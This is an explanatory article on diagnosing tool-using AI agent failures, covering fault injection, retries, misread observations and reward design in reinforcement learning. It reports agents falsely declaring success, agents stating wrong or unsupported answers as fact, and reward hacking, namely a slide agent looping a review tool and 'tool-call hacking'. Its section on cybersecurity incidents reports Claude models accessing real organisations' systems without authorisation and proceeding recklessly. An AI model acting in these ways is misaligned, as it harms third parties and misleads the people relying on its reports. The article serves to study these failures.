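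Trinh and colleagues then had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In 82% of Claude's tool-use failures on the database tasks, the agent explored at length but never took the critical step. In 73 to 93% of the GPT models' tool-use failures on these tasks, the agent called the right tool with wrong arguments. In 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude had written that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway, so lack of awareness does not explain every omission. The runs alone are not enough to determine whether training had discouraged the models from asking.

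### Fault injection

Developers can test how an agent copes with broken tools by breaking them on purpose. In fault injection, software between the agent and its tools makes some calls time out, return errors or return altered data. Rabanser and colleagues summarise the result as a ratio:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, 1)

One measure of fault tolerance divides an agent's accuracy with injected faults by its accuracy without them and caps the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20%, and most of their 15 models scored close to 1. The cap biases the ratio slightly downwards, because chance can lower the score of an unaffected agent but cannot raise it above 1. A single ratio can also hide differences in how faults affect the agent.

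Kraishan injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks with six models, and checked whether the environment ended in the same state as in a normal run by the same model. Two normal runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The match rate was 59.6% with a timeout, 59.2% with a renamed argument, and 60.4% with a silently altered value, all within the normal variation. Only the loss of a tool clearly reduced it, to 39.9%. Without the comparison between normal runs, a timeout would have seemed to change the final state in about 40% of runs.

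An agent can miss a fault even when the final state is unchanged. The agent treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of runs with an altered value. If the agent reads the altered value but doesn't write it to the database, the database can stay correct while the customer receives false information.

Kaynar and colleagues graded the answers from 2,100 runs, in which four agents attempted 30 tasks under nine types of fault. When a tool returned only part of the data, the agents stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission, they did so in 15.3% and admitted failure or gave no result in 78.1%. In one run with partial data, an agent added up half the rows of a table and reported revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. Recalculating the total from the retrieved rows would not expose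 this error, because those rows do add up to $32,000.

### What retries reveal

The right response to an error depends on the kind of error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) distinguish temporary failures from errors whose messages identify a faulty argument. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary failure, but correct the argument if it is faulty. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

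Retries can help locate the fault. If an identical call succeeds on the second attempt, the tool probably had a temporary problem. If only a changed call succeeds, the original arguments were probably wrong. If the agent gives up after a temporary failure, the tool caused the failure but the agent failed to recover from it.

Many models give up after a temporary error. Woo and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Changing the harness can help. When the researchers restated the error in a new user message with a sentence of advice, success after explicit errors on the ToolMaze benchmark rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion.

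Retrying is dangerous when the call changes something. If the refund tool times out, it may have paid the customer before the connection broke, and a second call could pay another €16. Before retrying, the agent should read the order again to check whether it records the refund.

Retries also don't fix persistent faults that produce no error message. In *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026), the weakest agent handled three of ten timeout scenarios properly. It handled all ten once a program around it retried failed calls. With out-of-date data, its score stayed at three or four out of ten whichever remedy the researchers tried.

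Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave invented answers in 7.0% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call at least three times, compared with 20.7% when they retried at most once. This does not show that retrying prevents invented answers, because the runs with few retries include those in which the tool returned partial data without an error, so nothing prompted the agent to retry.

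### Results on AutomationBench

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on office work across 47 simulated applications. Scripts check the final data and ignore what the agent says about it. They look for both required and forbidden changes, so an agent cannot succeed by e-mailing everyone in the company. In April 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 9.9% of the tasks. By December, Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* showed top scores of 68% in marketing and operations, but 43% in human resources. The benchmark went through several versions in that time, which may account for part of the change.

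The April results suggest that choosing among tools was not the main difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of tasks when it had to search for the right tools among about 500, and only 14.3% when it received just the tools it needed. Common failures included looking for data in the wrong application and handling only some of the items on a list. In most failed runs, the agent finished by declaring success (72% for Opus, 91% for Gemini and 84% for GPT-5.4).

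Newer models make most of the necessary changes but still make forbidden ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, an independent run of the benchmark that gives partial credit, Gemini 4 Neon completed 94% of the objectives. It scored 79.3% when objectives counted only if it had broken no rules.

### A refund for the wrong order

One of Zapier's tasks resembles the late-order case. The agent must update a deal with Meridian Corp, but the records also contain Meridian Solutions and Meridian Corporation. A final-state check detects an update to the wrong company but cannot show whether the agent misread the list or made a mistake writing the call.

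The same difficulty arises if the support agent refunds order 1038 because it copied the number from the wrong row of the order list. The refund call is faulty by the definition above because its argument is valid but wrong, although the call may only repeat an earlier error. The rule is to trace the wrong value to the step that introduced it and assign the failure to that step.

The developer should first compare the call the model wrote with the call the harness executed. In Gurram's experiment the two differed by design, and a developer who saw only the log of executed calls would have blamed the model. If the calls match, the developer should then search backwards for the agent's first use of 1038 and compare it with the observations before it.

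| What the trace shows | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on order 1041 throughout, and 1038 first appears in the refund call | Faulty call |
| The agent had already taken 1038 for the order in the complaint at step 3 | Misread observation, which the refund call repeated |
| The lookup tool returned 1038 when the agent asked for order 1041 | Faulty tool |
| The number in the call appears in no earlier message or observation | Invented argument, and so a faulty call |

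Sometimes the agent goes straight from the list to the refund without first naming an order, so the trace doesn't show whether it misread the row or miscopied the number. A rule that checks the order number against the complaint before payment would stop both errors.

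## Misread observations

When the support agent refunded order 1038, the complaint and the order list in its context were both accurate. An agent misreads an observation when the information it needs is in its context and correct, but it acts on a different version of that information. If the agent has the facts right and still chooses a bad action, the error is in the decision.

### Failures that look like misreading

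Failing to retrieve information is a different error from misreading it. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) analysed 142 failed tasks from five benchmarks. In the medical benchmark, the tool returned only part of a patient's records by default, and agents often carried on as if they had the full history. For each of the three models, at least 90% of the failures on this benchmark were failures to gather the necessary data. When the researchers added the total number of records and the number retrieved to the tool's output, these failures fell from ten to none for GPT-4.1. An agent that still stopped early after seeing these counts would be misreading them.

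HORIZON's "environment" category includes both misread observations and missing ones. Wang and colleagues use it for agents that misread their observations by overlooking error messages, but also for an agent that keeps using old column names because it never rechecked a database that had changed.

Information can also disappear when the harness shortens the context. If the delivery date was in the record at step 4 but not in the shortened context at step 7, the agent did not misread it at step 7. The full log still contains the date, so a developer has to reconstruct the context the model had when it acted. Similarly, in systems with several agents, an agent cannot misread a result it never received. Pitre and colleagues found 300 debates in which agents ignored a relevant result or did not share it with those who needed it.

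Finally, an agent may accurately read a false report. Accepting the false value is a misreading only if something else in the context contradicts it. In Kraishan's fault-injection tests, the 58.8% detection rate for silently altered values overstates how often agents noticed the changes, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs with no altered values.

### Forms of misreading

| Form | Example in the late-order case |
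|---|---|
| Wrong extraction | The agent takes the dispatch date, 4 March, for the delivery date |
| Wrong calculation | It has the right dates, 3 and 12 March, but concludes that the parcel was four days late |
| Missed change or error signal | The refund tool rejects the payment, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way |
| Wrong belief about the situation | It decides that the shop is a test system and that no real customer is waiting |

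It is hard to tell from what an agent writes whether it missed a signal. In Kraishan's experiment, models that reasoned before acting were 9.3 percentage points less likely than related models without reasoning to treat a faulty result as a problem in their next message, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. An agent may therefore respond to an error without mentioning it. Adding an instruction to check every tool result did not change how often agents reported a fault.

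Missing a change that no observation states outright is a borderline case of misreading. Agents working with files often lost track of which folder they were in, though they could have worked it out from their earlier commands. This error accounted for 23% of GPT-4.1's failures on the file-system tasks in Aegis. After Song and colleagues made the tool confirm the new folder and list its contents each time the agent changed folders, these failures fell from three to one.

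Published categories divide these forms differently. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, sort failures into four groups: policy violations, incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs, contextual misinterpretation and hallucination, and incomplete work. The retrieval group has six causes:

- stating something that differs from the output
- miscounting or giving a wrong total
- choosing the wrong item when the right one is listed
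- missing data that would have changed the action
- attributing data to the wrong person or object
- using a wrong value, such as a price or date

This group combines extraction with calculation. "Contextual misinterpretation" refers to misunderstanding the user's request, so its frequency does not measure how often agents misread tool output.

Saeidi and colleagues used the categories to choose helper programs for four Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. One helper rewrites tool output more clearly, but none of the best configurations for τ-bench included it. Those configurations all used a memory of recent user messages, usually with a helper that extracts the relevant policy rules. These models may have had more trouble keeping track of requests and rules than reading tool output, although the rewriting helper may also have been ineffective.

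### The miscounted T-shirts

Misinterpreted output was among the most common critical errors in AgentRx, and one case from its τ-bench runs shows how a program can detect it. The agent retrieved a shop's product record and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, but the record showed a different number. Software built by Barke and colleagues generated a check for this step that counted the available options in the tool's response and compared the total with the agent's statement.

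Under one definition, a failure counts as misinterpretation only if the agent had received relevant output by the time it failed and had stated or implied a conclusion from it. That conclusion must also contradict the output, omit a crucial part of it or contain a clear error of logic or arithmetic. Giving a language model evidence from automatic checks raised its accuracy in labelling τ-bench failures of this kind from 66.7% to 100%, although this result covers only eight runs, each judged three times.

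The recount proves the agent's number was wrong, but not how the agent misread the observation. The agent may have included options that were out of stock, which would be wrong extraction, or it may have picked out the right options and miscounted them. If the agent had listed the options before counting, the list would show which mistake it made.

### The isolation test

A developer can test whether a model can read an observation by showing it that observation alone and repeating the question. For the T-shirts, the developer would give the model the product record in a fresh context and ask how many options are available. If it miscounts again, the record is probably too confusing or the count too difficult for it. If it counts correctly, it can read the record, but something in the original run may have interfered.

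The original step also has to be rerun unchanged, because a run selected for its failure may have failed by chance. A model that miscounts 10% of the time in any context would pass a single isolated test 90% of the time. The effect of the context is the difference between the error rates in the original context and in isolation, each measured over many attempts.

Several versions of the test are possible, and success means something different in each:

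| What the model receives | What it has to do | What frequent success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The full context, unchanged | Continue the task | The original error was partly bad luck |
| The full context | Answer a direct question about the fact | It can find the fact when asked, but may not use it unprompted |
| The complete observation alone | Answer the same question | It can read the observation without the rest of the context |
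| Only the relevant values | Do the calculation | It can calculate once someone has extracted the values |

Song and colleagues used the last version. They had found that errors in processing tool output made up 25% of GPT-4.1's failures on airline tasks, 67% on retail tasks and 33% on customer-management tasks. Many of these errors involved simple operations. Comparisons, such as finding all items below a certain price, accounted for 33% of the errors, calculations and retrieval for 25% each, and sorting for 17%. In one case, the agent collected all the right handling times for customer-service cases but miscalculated their average. When given only the list of times and asked for the average, the model consistently answered correctly.

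The exact shares of failures that involve errors in processing tool output are uncertain. The paper's counts for GPT-4.1 before any changes to the tools are 5 of 12 airline failures (42%), 5 of 11 retail failures (45%) and 1 of 6 customer-management failures (17%). On either set of figures, these errors are common in the airline and retail tasks.

Song and colleagues conclude that distraction caused the errors, because an agent's context also contains instructions, policies and old tool results unrelated to the operation. The test shows that GPT-4.1 could do the arithmetic, and other experiments have found that longer inputs alone can lower accuracy. But besides reducing the amount of irrelevant text, the researchers extracted the values for the model and told it which operation to perform. A direct question may also prompt a model to write out its working, which it might skip in the middle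 of a task. The researchers do not report how many failures they retested or how often they repeated each question.

They then moved some of the processing into the tools, so that they returned, for example, a list of products already sorted by price. Errors in processing tool output fell from 14 to 6 across the five benchmarks. This confirms that operations such as sorting were an obstacle, but it is weak evidence for distraction, since presorted results would also help a model that was bad at sorting.

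### Correct reading followed by a wrong action

Asking a model directly about its situation, with the full context available, can distinguish a misread observation from a bad decision. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, did this for 19,663 situations from simulated households, games, customer service, web navigation, coding and other tasks. They asked each model to choose the next action from a list and, separately, to answer factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. They tested 17 fast systems, which choose an option without writing out reasoning, and one reasoning model, GPT-6.1.

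Among the six most accurate systems, 73 to 85% of wrong actions occurred in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. GPT-6.1 had the highest share, but it answered all the questions correctly in 94.3% of situations, so most of its errors would fall there even if misreading had no effect on its choices. Its rate of wrong actions was 29.9% when it had at least one fact wrong, compared with 10.5% when it had them all right.

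The factual questions may also miss the fact that mattered. Suppose the support agent correctly says which order was late and by how many days, then pays the wrong refund. It may have misread the policy, which neither question covered. Li and colleagues give a condition that the questions must meet. Take a group S of situations that all have the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s. The answers are sufficient to determine a correct action only if

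⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

At least one action must be correct in every situation that shares those answers. Otherwise, a model could have all the answers and still lack the information it needs to choose correctly.

The researchers generated situations that met this condition. Some models answered all the factual questions correctly and chose the right action every time when given only the facts, but their accuracy dropped by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both from the full record. A program that chose the action from these models' own factual answers was right 96 to 100% of the time, so the models had read the record correctly but failed to combine the facts. In the realistic situations, supplying the correct answers raised accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two systems. In the household tasks, one system gained 16 points when told the next sub-goal, but no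 more than 5 from any set of facts.

### A hard case: real systems taken for a simulation

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were working on security exercises with fictional targets. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In July, Anthropic had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the real systems as part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that interpretation, concluding that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

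The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. In a form of the isolation test, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly judged the system to be real for only 1% of its actions. It had described the results as simulated for 72% and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

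The contrast is large, but distracting text wasn't the only thing missing from the isolated copies' context. They also hadn't been told that the exercise was simulated, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to doubt signs of reality. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the systems are real, and each result is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one result, the probability should rise only to 3%, while a copy that started at 50% would be at 75%. But the model that started at 1% should reach 71% after five independent results and 99.8% after ten. It can reasonably dismiss one sign, but hundreds are hard to justify dismissing. The model avoided concluding that the systems were real by assuming a better simulation, at one point calling its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

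If this false belief caused the model's conduct, changing the belief should change the conduct. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of restarts in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model took the harmful action in about 45% of restarts with or without these signs. Only an unambiguous notice that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of restarts.

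Misreading explains only part of these results, because Mythos 5 often acted after acknowledging that the target might be real. Its belief still mattered, since it stopped when it was certain the target was real. The model appears to have discounted the evidence and also to have been willing to proceed unless harm was certain. Anthropic calls the first fault biased reasoning and the second recklessness.

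The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth need different diagnoses. In one, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be signs of a real system, while the model in the run judged only 31% that way. This model's actions depended much more on its belief. When Anthropic restarted it near the end of the run, it backed off every time if a statement that the target was real had been added to its reasoning, and never if the added statement was that the internet was simulated. Misreading is therefore a better explanation, though the goal of finishing the task may have influenced how the model read the evidence. When the instructions allowed it to give up without penalty, it abandoned the task in every restart from the point where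 its original target had gone offline.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part instead of finding out whether it had permission. The original instructions did not specify which systems were in scope. Further evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often Opus 4.7 acted against the target (69% of restarts before and 67% after). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those actions only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

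These experiments are limited because language models classified most of the outputs, and because the restarted runs still contained the model's earlier conduct, which may have made it more likely to continue. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of restarts when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

Anthropic's isolation test also removed the earlier context and the unfinished task together, so it cannot show which of them biased the reading. Researchers could separate the two by giving a fresh copy the whole record, including the claim that the exercise was simulated, and asking it only to judge whether the systems were real. If the copy judged them real, the pressure to finish the task would be the likelier source of the bias. If it also judged them simulated, the record would be enough to mislead it.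 To find out how much of the conduct the misreading caused, researchers would still have to vary the evidence and measure both what the model says and what it does.

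## Rewards that reinforce the wrong steps

An agent may misread a result or make a faulty call once by chance, but if it keeps doing so, one possible cause is reinforcement learning. Training can go wrong in at least three ways that look alike in the finished agent. The reward may favour steps that do not help with the task. The reward may be right, but the training method may credit it to the wrong steps. Or the reward may vary so little between runs that the model learns almost nothing from it.

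Suppose that after training, the shop's support agent keeps reading the same order and never issues the refund. The developers may have rewarded every successful call slightly, and reading an order always succeeds. Refund calls may instead have appeared mostly in long runs that failed for other reasons, so training discouraged them. Or almost all the training runs may have earned the same score, and the agent drifted into a routine that has little to do with the complaint. The first problem calls for a different reward, the second for a different way of dividing the reward among steps, and the third for different training tasks.

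### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

An outcome reward scores only the final result of a run. If an agent takes ten steps to process a refund, it receives one score for all ten, and training has to identify by trial and error which steps mattered. To speed up training, developers often add rewards for individual steps, a practice known as reward shaping.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved which bonuses are safe in every task. Let Φ be a function that gives each state of the task a number, such as an estimate of how close the task is to completion. A step from state s to state s′ earns the bonus

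γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is 0 at the end of every run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That amount is the same for all runs from the same starting point, so the bonus cannot change which behaviour earns the most.

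If γ = 1 and opening the right order raises Φ by 1, closing it again lowers Φ by 1 and cancels the bonus. Opening and closing the order a hundred times therefore adds nothing to the total reward, whereas a flat bonus of 1 for each opening would add 100. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into the same problem as the flat bonus in 1998 with a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

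Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the best behaviour in at least one task, though it may be harmless in others. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best behaviour, and a model can get stuck on something worse.

### The slide-making agent

Kumar and Arunachalam (2026), in *Learning to Present*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to make business presentations with 14 tools for research, planning, design and review. They describe the reward for each step as

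r = (Q_new − Q_old) + r_action

Q is a quality score between 0 and 1 that covers structure, appearance and content, among other things. The second term, r_action, is +0.01 for a successful call, +0.1 for successfully finishing the presentation and −0.02 for a failed call.

The changes in quality add up to the final quality minus the starting quality, so the first term rewards the final result, spread across the steps. Kumar and Arunachalam cite the shaping theorem to support their reward, but the theorem does not cover the flat bonus of 0.01, which the agent receives whether or not the call achieves anything. The review_deck tool reports on the state of the presentation and always succeeds.

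During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test later. The average reward kept rising while the quality of the presentations fell to zero:

| Training steps | Average training reward | Quality at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.95 | |
| 150–199 | −0.66 | 0.724 at step 200 |
| 250–299 | −0.38 | 0 at step 300 |
| 500 onwards | −0.13 to −0.08 | 0 at step 1,000 |

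The checkpoint from step 200 completed 95.8% of the test presentations. Its quality score was well above the untrained model's 0.544 and not far below Claude Opus 4.6's 0.794. The checkpoint from step 300 made two useful calls and then reviewed the presentation for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000, the model called the review tool on all 35 turns. It produced no slides but received a reward of 0.01 for each call, or 0.35 in total.

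A presentation with a quality of 0.724 scores more than twice as much as this loop from its quality alone, but the loop was safe. Training deducted 2 points for an output that the software could not read as a tool call and 1 point for a call that failed. If a new slide raises quality by 0.1 and training judges each call on its own, attempting a slide scores better than reviewing only when more than 91% of attempts succeed. Without the 0.01 bonus, the threshold would still be about 91%. On these assumptions, the penalty for failure did more than the bonus to make reviewing attractive.

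Kumar and Arunachalam blame the bonus and two other choices. They had switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. They also compared only two outputs at a time and used only which one scored higher, so a lead of 0.01 counted as much as a lead of 0.8. They did not retrain the model with one choice changed at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown. They propose penalizing the agent for using tools that only report on the state of the task, or giving less reward for each repeated use. A penalty for using these tools would make the safe option less attractive, which removing the bonus alone might not do.

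### Tool calls that do not inform the answer

A reward can also be misspecified because it leaves something out. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied research agents that search the web, document collections and databases to answer questions. Developers commonly train such agents with the reward

R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

where R_format measures whether the output follows the required format, R_answer measures whether the final answer is right, and λ sets the balance between the two. This formula contains no bonus for each call. However, it pays as much for a right answer that the model remembered as for one that it found in the documents, so an agent can learn to search as a formality. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward with well-formed calls and right answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools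 return.

They describe two signs: the agent settles on a few tools or a fixed pattern of calls, and its reasoning and answers stay the same when someone changes the tool results. The first sign is weak evidence by itself, because one tool may be enough for the questions. In DeepResearcher, a research agent, calls concentrated on fewer tools as training went on. Giving this agent more sources of information did not reliably help. Its score fell from 64.3% to 61.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, but rose from 66.6% to 67.4% on a similar set.

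Ma and colleagues based a direct test on the second sign. They required the agent to state after each search whether the results were helpful and which documents it was relying on. If the agent said yes, they replaced the cited documents with unrelated text and measured how far the probability of a "yes" fell. If it said no, they inserted a passage that looked relevant and measured how far the probability rose. During training they rewarded the agent when this probability moved in the right direction, when it cited documents correctly and when the cited documents supported its answers. The trained agent scored 67.2% on HotpotQA. Adding an irrelevant tool lowered its score on one set of biomedical questions from 45.6% to 43.9%, while DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

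The test measures the agent's verdict on the documents, not its final answer, so an agent trained on it could learn to recognise helpful documents and still answer from memory. When unrelated text replaces the documents, even an agent that normally uses its sources might fall back on memory and give the same answer. A document that states a different answer would show more clearly whether the agent uses its sources.

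Paying for tool use only when the result is right can prevent some of these problems. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a model that judges which of two long answers is better and can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature first. The reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

R_EM is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one, and R_tool is 1 for choosing the right tool and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.5, the reward for a right judgement is 1.5 with the right tool and 1 without it. The reward for a wrong judgement is 0 whichever tool is chosen, because the sign term is then 0.

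Hu and colleagues retrained the model with other versions of the reward. When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong judgement, the model searched far too much. When they gave no reward for tool use, it avoided the tools and judged less accurately. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no significant difference. Requiring a correct judgement therefore seems to matter more than the size of the tool reward. But this requirement does not rule out tool-call hacking, because with two possible answers, a model that searches the right source, ignores the results and guesses will still receive the full reward of 1.5 half the time.

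### How GRPO divides credit

Even a perfect outcome reward has to be divided among the steps that led to it. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each run's reward Rᵢ with the group's average:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Aᵢ is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes everything the model wrote in that run more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. As in the basic method of reinforcement learning, every token in a run gets the same credit, whether its step was good or bad.

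The resulting mistakes often cancel out over many runs, but *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) shows how they can accumulate and discourage tool calls, even when most runs succeed. It examines a version of GRPO that counts each run's reward once per turn, where a turn is one output from the model. Suppose the model attempts a task four times. Three runs succeed, each with 2 turns and 20 tokens of tool calls. The fourth fails after 4 turns and 120 tokens of tool calls.

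The successful runs contribute six turns with a reward of 1, and the failed run contributes four turns with a reward of 0. The mean reward over the ten turns is 0.6, and the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.490. Each turn in the successful runs therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.490 = +0.816, and each turn in the failed run has an advantage of (0 − 0.6) / 0.490 = −1.225.

| | Three successful runs | One failed run |
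|---|---|---|
| Turns in total | 6 | 4 |
| Tool tokens in total | 60 | 120 |
| Advantage of each token | +0.816 | −1.225 |
| Sum over the tool tokens | +49 | −147 |

The tool tokens receive a total of −98, although three of the four runs succeeded. The version of GRPO that counts each run once gives a lower total, −173, because the failed run is then further below the average.

The paper proves a general rule for the version that counts turns. If M⁺ and M⁻ are the numbers of turns in successful and failed runs, and m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool tokens per turn in each, the total is

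√(M⁺M⁻) × (m⁺ − m⁻)

In the example this is √24 × (10 − 30) = −98. The total is negative exactly when failed runs contain more tool tokens per turn than successful ones. If the failed run had contained 40 tool tokens, or 10 per turn, the total would have been zero.

### What negative credit does to an agent

Long runs can make the imbalance worse. Many training programs average over all the tokens in a batch, which gives a long run more weight than a short one. Suppose each successful run in the example has 200 tokens in total and the failed run has 800. If every run had equal weight, the average credit for tool use would be +0.015 per token. The average over all tokens is −98 / 1,400 = −0.07. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* reports experiments in which weighting by length turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches.

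After a tool call fails, models tend to make another call on the next turn, and they retry more often in runs that end in failure. Every retry in such a run receives the same negative advantage as the original failed call, even if the retry worked. Training can therefore discourage an agent from recovering from errors.

A 3-billion-parameter model showed the expected decline when the researchers trained it to solve mathematics problems by running code. Its accuracy first improved, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. It still used tools about as often as before, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully.

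The rate of tool use stayed stable, which shows that a negative total does not by itself make tool calls rarer. When a run reaches a state from which nearly every continuation fails, tool calls made there receive negative credit, but so do the alternatives. Because probabilities must sum to 1, these effects largely cancel out with enough samples. With only eight runs of each task, as in these experiments, many alternatives never appear, and training lowers the probability of whichever calls the model happened to try. Some of that negative credit may also be deserved, since failed runs can contain useless calls.

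Changing how the reward is divided, while keeping the reward itself the same, tests the explanation more strongly. The paper's main correction applies when the average advantage of the tool tokens in a group is negative. It adds the same amount to each of those tokens to raise the average to zero. In the worked example, the average is −98 / 180 = −0.544, so adding 0.544 changes the advantage of the tool tokens to +1.361 in the successful runs and −0.680 in the failed one.

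The full method has two more parts. One compares the rewards of runs that used tools with those of runs that answered directly, and the other trains the model again on calls from earlier successful runs. Together they raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Leaving out the correction for negative credit lowered the smaller model's average to 30.3%.

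That drop supports the explanation, since the reward for each run stayed the same. But leaving out either of the other two parts caused a similar drop, so negative credit was probably not the only problem. The correction also encourages tool use in general, which may have helped for other reasons. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the researchers did not measure how much the results vary when the same training is repeated.

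### Rewards that barely vary

GRPO learns only from differences in reward between runs of the same task. If all the runs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. GRPO also magnifies very small differences because it divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1, so an accidental gain of 0.01 is reinforced as strongly as solving the task.

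Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small models on simple tasks, including a choice between two gambles, a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a walk across a slippery frozen lake. Early in training on the gambles, the models wrote varied reasoning about the options. Later they repeated the same phrases, and their performance eventually collapsed. The paper calls this pattern the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a phrase that once earned a reward, so the model produces it more often, and the next round of training runs contains even less variety.

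The spread of rewards often narrowed before the average reward fell. With PPO, a training method in which a second model estimates the expected reward, the spread in the frozen-lake task dropped sharply at step 40 and the average collapsed at step 90. In the gambling task, the spread was lowest around step 70, and the average peaked around step 120. In Sokoban, both fell near step 10, so the spread gave no early warning. Spikes in update size usually came late, and the models seldom recovered after them.

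A narrow spread can be a bad sign, but it also appears when an agent has mastered a task. In the frozen-lake run, performance was close to its best when the spread dropped. Developers therefore also have to look at the average.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tried training only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. On the frozen lake, keeping the most variable 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the length of the experiment. This suggests that tasks with nearly constant rewards contributed to the collapse, at least with PPO. The effect was weaker with GRPO.

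### Testing whether reasoning depends on the task

An agent's reasoning can also vary in wording but have little to do with the task. The support agent might write "I should check the details before deciding" for one customer and "Let me review everything carefully first" for another, but either sentence would suit any complaint. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*.

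The usual measure of variety, entropy, can miss it. Let X be the input and Z the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning has two parts:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies when the model is given the same input repeatedly. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero.

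Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, so Wang, Gui and colleagues use a matching test. They take a set of inputs and the reasoning the model wrote for each, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write each piece of reasoning after every input in the set. If the reasoning depends on the input, the true input should usually give the highest probability. With 64 inputs, random guessing would pick the right one 1.56% of the time, so a result near that level indicates collapse. The test requires access to the model's probabilities but no second model.

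During training, scores on this test often fell before task performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, the best version of the test correlated with success at +0.39, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy measures. That correlation is modest, so the test is more useful for warning of possible problems than for predicting success.

The proposed cause is again a lack of variation in the rewards. Training usually includes terms that keep the model close to its original version or keep its output varied. These terms apply to every task, regardless of the rewards. When a task's runs all earn similar rewards, these terms dominate the update and can gradually remove the parts of the reasoning that are specific to the task.

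To test this, the researchers sorted Sokoban puzzles by how much their rewards varied and trained a separate model on each quarter:

| Puzzles used for training | Success rate | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Most varied rewards | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Least varied rewards | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The models trained on puzzles with varied rewards did much better, although success was practically the same for the bottom two quarters. The quarters probably differed in difficulty too, which could also explain the result, because a puzzle that the model always fails has constant rewards and is too hard to teach it much.

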